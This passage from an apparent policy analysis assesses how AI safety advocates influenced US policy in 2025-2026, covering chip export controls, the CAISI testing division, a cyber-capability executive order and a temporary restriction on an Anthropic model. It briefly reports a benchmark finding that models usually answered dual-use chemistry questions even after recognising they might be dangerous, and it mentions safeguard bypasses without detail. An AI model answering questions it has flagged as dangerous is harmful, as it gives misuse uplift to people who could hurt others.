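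Testing was among the more active parts. CAISI published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with its British counterpart to assess the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. These evaluations helped officials see how far behind China was, but gave the public no information about the dangers of American models. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies used the results.

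By November 2026, the division had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had asked the division's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The division, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

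Some work continued through Scale AI, which in October released 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the division, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported. Each question could serve a harmless or harmful purpose. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised that the question might be dangerous. Because findings like this bear directly on misuse, testing does more for safety per dollar than its budget suggests.

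It is unclear what would have happened without the advocates. The division existed before Trump returned to office, so they only needed to preserve it, and OpenAI was also asking for more money for it. Comparing the comments that advocates sent in March 2025 with successive drafts of the Action Plan could help show their influence. An account from Ball or his colleagues of which comments they used would be better evidence.

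### The security concerns of 2026

The administration's view of AI risk changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to the Wilson Center, people involved in the discussions told reporters that Anthropic's leaders had described the model to the White House in March as an "unstoppable weapon". Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said on ChinaTalk in June that the release of Mythos had caused "a sea change in Washington on AI policy".

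Three official actions followed, each of which dealt with American models.

**The June executive order.** Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. Under the order, intelligence and security agencies set a secret threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities. Participating developers are asked to give the government any model that crosses it up to 30 days before the model's first release to selected partners.

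The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The agencies finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but the White House still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

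In June, BIS sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't easily tell which of its users were American, and some of its own staff were presumably foreign nationals, so it withdrew the model altogether. The model had gone on sale on a Tuesday and was offline by that Friday. A phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, about ways to bypass the model's safeguards apparently prompted the letter.

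The restriction was temporary, but it was the strongest action the administration took against any American model in 2026, and it affected the company that had campaigned hardest for export controls. It applied to foreigners rather than to dangerous uses, so in principle an American criminal could have kept access.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce it. Trump also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which David Sacks co-chairs.

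EFF, a civil liberties group, called the whole approach "haphazard at best". AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation now wanted formal rules. They told Politico that improvised restrictions did more damage than anything Biden had proposed, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

These events score better on safety effect than the chip rules because they concern what American models can do. It is harder to judge what would have happened without the advocates. Mythos would have alarmed officials whoever described it, and Jassy is not a safety advocate. But somebody had to measure the model's abilities and tell the White House, and Anthropic did both. The text of the June letter and notes from the March meetings would show whether officials relied on Anthropic's tests or reached their own view.

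### The four routes side by side

| Route | Uptake by the administration | Durability by early December 2026 | Safety effect | Would it have happened without advocates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Partial: brief H20 limit, no Blackwell sales, remote access rule | H20 limit lasted three months; the November rule is new | Indirect: a longer lead, which companies need not use for safety | Mostly yes, because hawks wanted the same limits |
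| Opposing pre-emption | None: the administration went on challenging state laws | No federal pre-emption law yet | Depends on which laws the states pass | Probably, given the 99–1 vote |
| Testing and standards | Good at first, through the Action Plan | Poor: the division stopped publishing and lost its leaders | Direct but small | Unclear: the division predates Trump |
| Security concerns of 2026 | Strong but mostly voluntary | The Fable 5 limit was temporary; the order and accord remain | Direct, mainly on cyberattacks | Partly: new capabilities alarmed officials, but Anthropic warned them |

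None of the four routes produced a lasting, binding limit on American developers. Chip controls produced binding rules, but these apply to exporters and data centres. The comparison is also biased in favour of the security route, because officials acted on it when models had become much more dangerous, whereas advocates in early 2025 had no model like Mythos to cite.

The routes weren't entirely separate either. BIS used its export powers to restrict Fable 5, and in October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Advocates who want limits on American developers might welcome that use of the law. But their chip campaign didn't create the power, since BIS had sent Nvidia the same kind of private notice in 2022.

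### A bridge to Congress or to the executive

Chip advocacy won far more agreement in Congress than in the administration. Several chip bills passed one chamber or a committee, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. Every binding chip limit of the period came from the executive branch, which also loosened several.

China hawks had built much of the support for chip controls in Congress before AI safety advocates drew on it. Members of both parties had "cheered" the controls since 2022, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Advocates added arguments, letters and perhaps staff, but they didn't have to persuade Congress to distrust China.

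It is unclear whether legislators who worked with advocates on chips will also support limits on American companies. Congress has become more interested in such limits. Lau and colleagues report that House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, with one Republican and two Democratic co-chairs and more than two dozen members. None of the chip bills' main sponsors is a co-chair.

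The election explains this interest better than the chip campaign does. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Comparing Republicans' votes would help separate the two causes. If those who sponsored chip bills later backed the FRONTIER Act more often than similar Republicans who hadn't, the alliance would probably deserve some credit.

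### Whether the executive moved only in November

The administration published its toughest chip rule 13 days after the election and 18 days after the New York Times story about Alice Huang. Some of the work had begun much earlier, so officials may not have acted only because of the political crisis, despite the timing.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and requested records from Nvidia in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also came before the crisis. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that those subsidiaries might have been buying Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, though Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap for the guidance to close.

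In July Trump's nominee to oversee export controls promised to work with Congress to keep them effective, according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026). Nominees often make such promises to the senators whose votes they need. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* is better evidence because it shows that a small group was already working on the rule by late August, two months before the scandal.

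The drafters still needed someone to release their proposals. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington’s China Hawks*, said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others had advanced proposals that "had been languishing". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted restrictions that might anger Beijing. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, called the Nvidia affair "an accelerant".

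The same report describes several other moves in those weeks. The administration fined an American investment firm for funding a Chinese AI company and considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Oracle cancelled a $7 billion deal to lease computing power to Tencent in Southeast Asia after officials raised concerns. This was a broad turn against China, and a single rule's drafters or a few safety groups are unlikely to have caused it.

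So the executive had started before November, but the crisis probably determined when the rule came out and may have determined whether it came out at all. The department's internal schedule would resolve much of this uncertainty. A release date agreed before 29 October would be evidence against the scandal as the cause. If Lutnick had a finished draft in September and refused to sign it, the scandal and the election were probably decisive.

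Either way, the advocates' contribution was to ask early. The House China committee had also asked early, but the administration had ignored it for much of the previous two years. The incoming Democratic majority might even disband the committee. Good relations with the hawks could not make officials act while Trump wanted calm with Beijing.

### Whether the alliance opened doors or made enemies

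People who favoured the alliance thought the hawks understood AI better than the advocates' other possible allies did. UnHerd (2025) argued in April that the accelerationists had the most power over White House AI policy but might understand least about what was coming, while national security hawks had "a clearer view of the future". On this view, officials who take AI seriously as a weapon are more likely to see it as a danger.

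Events in the spring of 2026 partly support that. Officials worried about Mythos mainly as a means of attack. But the model's abilities prompted this worry, and officials treated models and chips as separate subjects. McGuire complained in June that Canadians couldn't use Fable 5 while loopholes still let China get the chips used to make such models. If chip advocacy had prepared officials to worry about models, the same officials would probably have closed those loopholes by then.

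Funders seem satisfied with at least some of the groups involved. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that a co-founder of the Institute for Progress would run the funder's grants for US AI policy. It praised the institute's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact". Counterfactual impact is the hardest of the four tests, but the announcement gives no example of it, and Coefficient Giving had supported the institute from early on. The institute also works on immigration and science funding, so little of its record may come from its work on chips.

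Coefficient Giving has funded work specifically on chips. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, its grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, included $240,597 for an AI chip export control initiative at the Institute for Security and Technology. A published evaluation of which officials the initiative reached and what they did next would be more useful than general praise.

The argument that the alliance made enemies starts with Nvidia, which had billions of dollars at stake in a chip bill and responded with a campaign against "doomers". Without the advocates' push for chip controls, Nvidia would have had much less reason to attack safety groups. The attack also hurt Nvidia by shocking Republicans who supported the bill, according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*.

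White House hostility had sources other than chip controls. In Paris in February 2025, two months before ARI's first letter on the H20, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Sacks's complaint that October was about state laws. He accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

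Sacks raised chips later, on his podcast in March 2026, after he had left the White House post. He objected that Anthropic wanted companies to need permission "to release new models or to sell GPUs anywhere in the world". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media watchdog, reported that he called this excessively heavy-handed. The chip campaign gave him another complaint, but he would probably have opposed the advocates anyway.

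Leicht attributes the hostility to party politics. "There are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators," he wrote, so Sacks could attack safety advocates without starting a fight inside his own party. Attacking people worried about jobs or children would have angered powerful Republicans. This suggests that advocates needed Republican defenders and had not gained them through the alliance. Banks defended his bill as "America First" but did not defend the advocates.

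Leicht also doubted that removing the tech right would bring back the H20 limit, because Jensen Huang had built his own relationship with Trump. Events have supported Leicht so far, since Sacks left his post in early 2026 and BIS kept approving H200 buyers that summer.

Advocates may also have lost trust by changing their language for each audience. Leicht warned in *Threading the Needle* in May 2025 that obvious political opportunism could hurt AI policy with both parties. ARI could be accused of this because its letters emphasised trade leverage in April, national security in July and American customers in September. These arguments are compatible, and lobbyists commonly choose arguments to suit the reader, but an official who noticed the changes might wonder which reason was ARI's real one.

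Anthropic is the best test of whether agreeing with the administration about China earned any goodwill. In April 2025 the company urged BIS to keep and strengthen the diffusion rule, mostly to keep the US ahead of China. After Sacks later accused it of regulatory capture, co-founder Jack Clark said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

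The agreement didn't protect Anthropic. EFF argued in a court brief that the Pentagon had acted against the company to punish it for being uncooperative, not out of real concern for national security. In October 2026 Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon, Stan reported. Defence officials have more reason than most to value a company that wants to keep chips from China's army, so their hostility is fairly strong evidence that chip advocacy gained Anthropic little access at the Pentagon.

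The advocates may have earned more goodwill with people who had less power at the time. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for technology companies, told the Wall Street Journal in November that national security "gives all sides cover to deal". The Journal also found that the Nvidia scandal had emboldened those in and around the administration who favour regulating AI. If Bessent or Rubio now backed binding tests for American models, and their staff traced the idea to people they had met through the chip fight, the alliance would have given the advocates access that mattered. Neither man had publicly backed such tests by early December.
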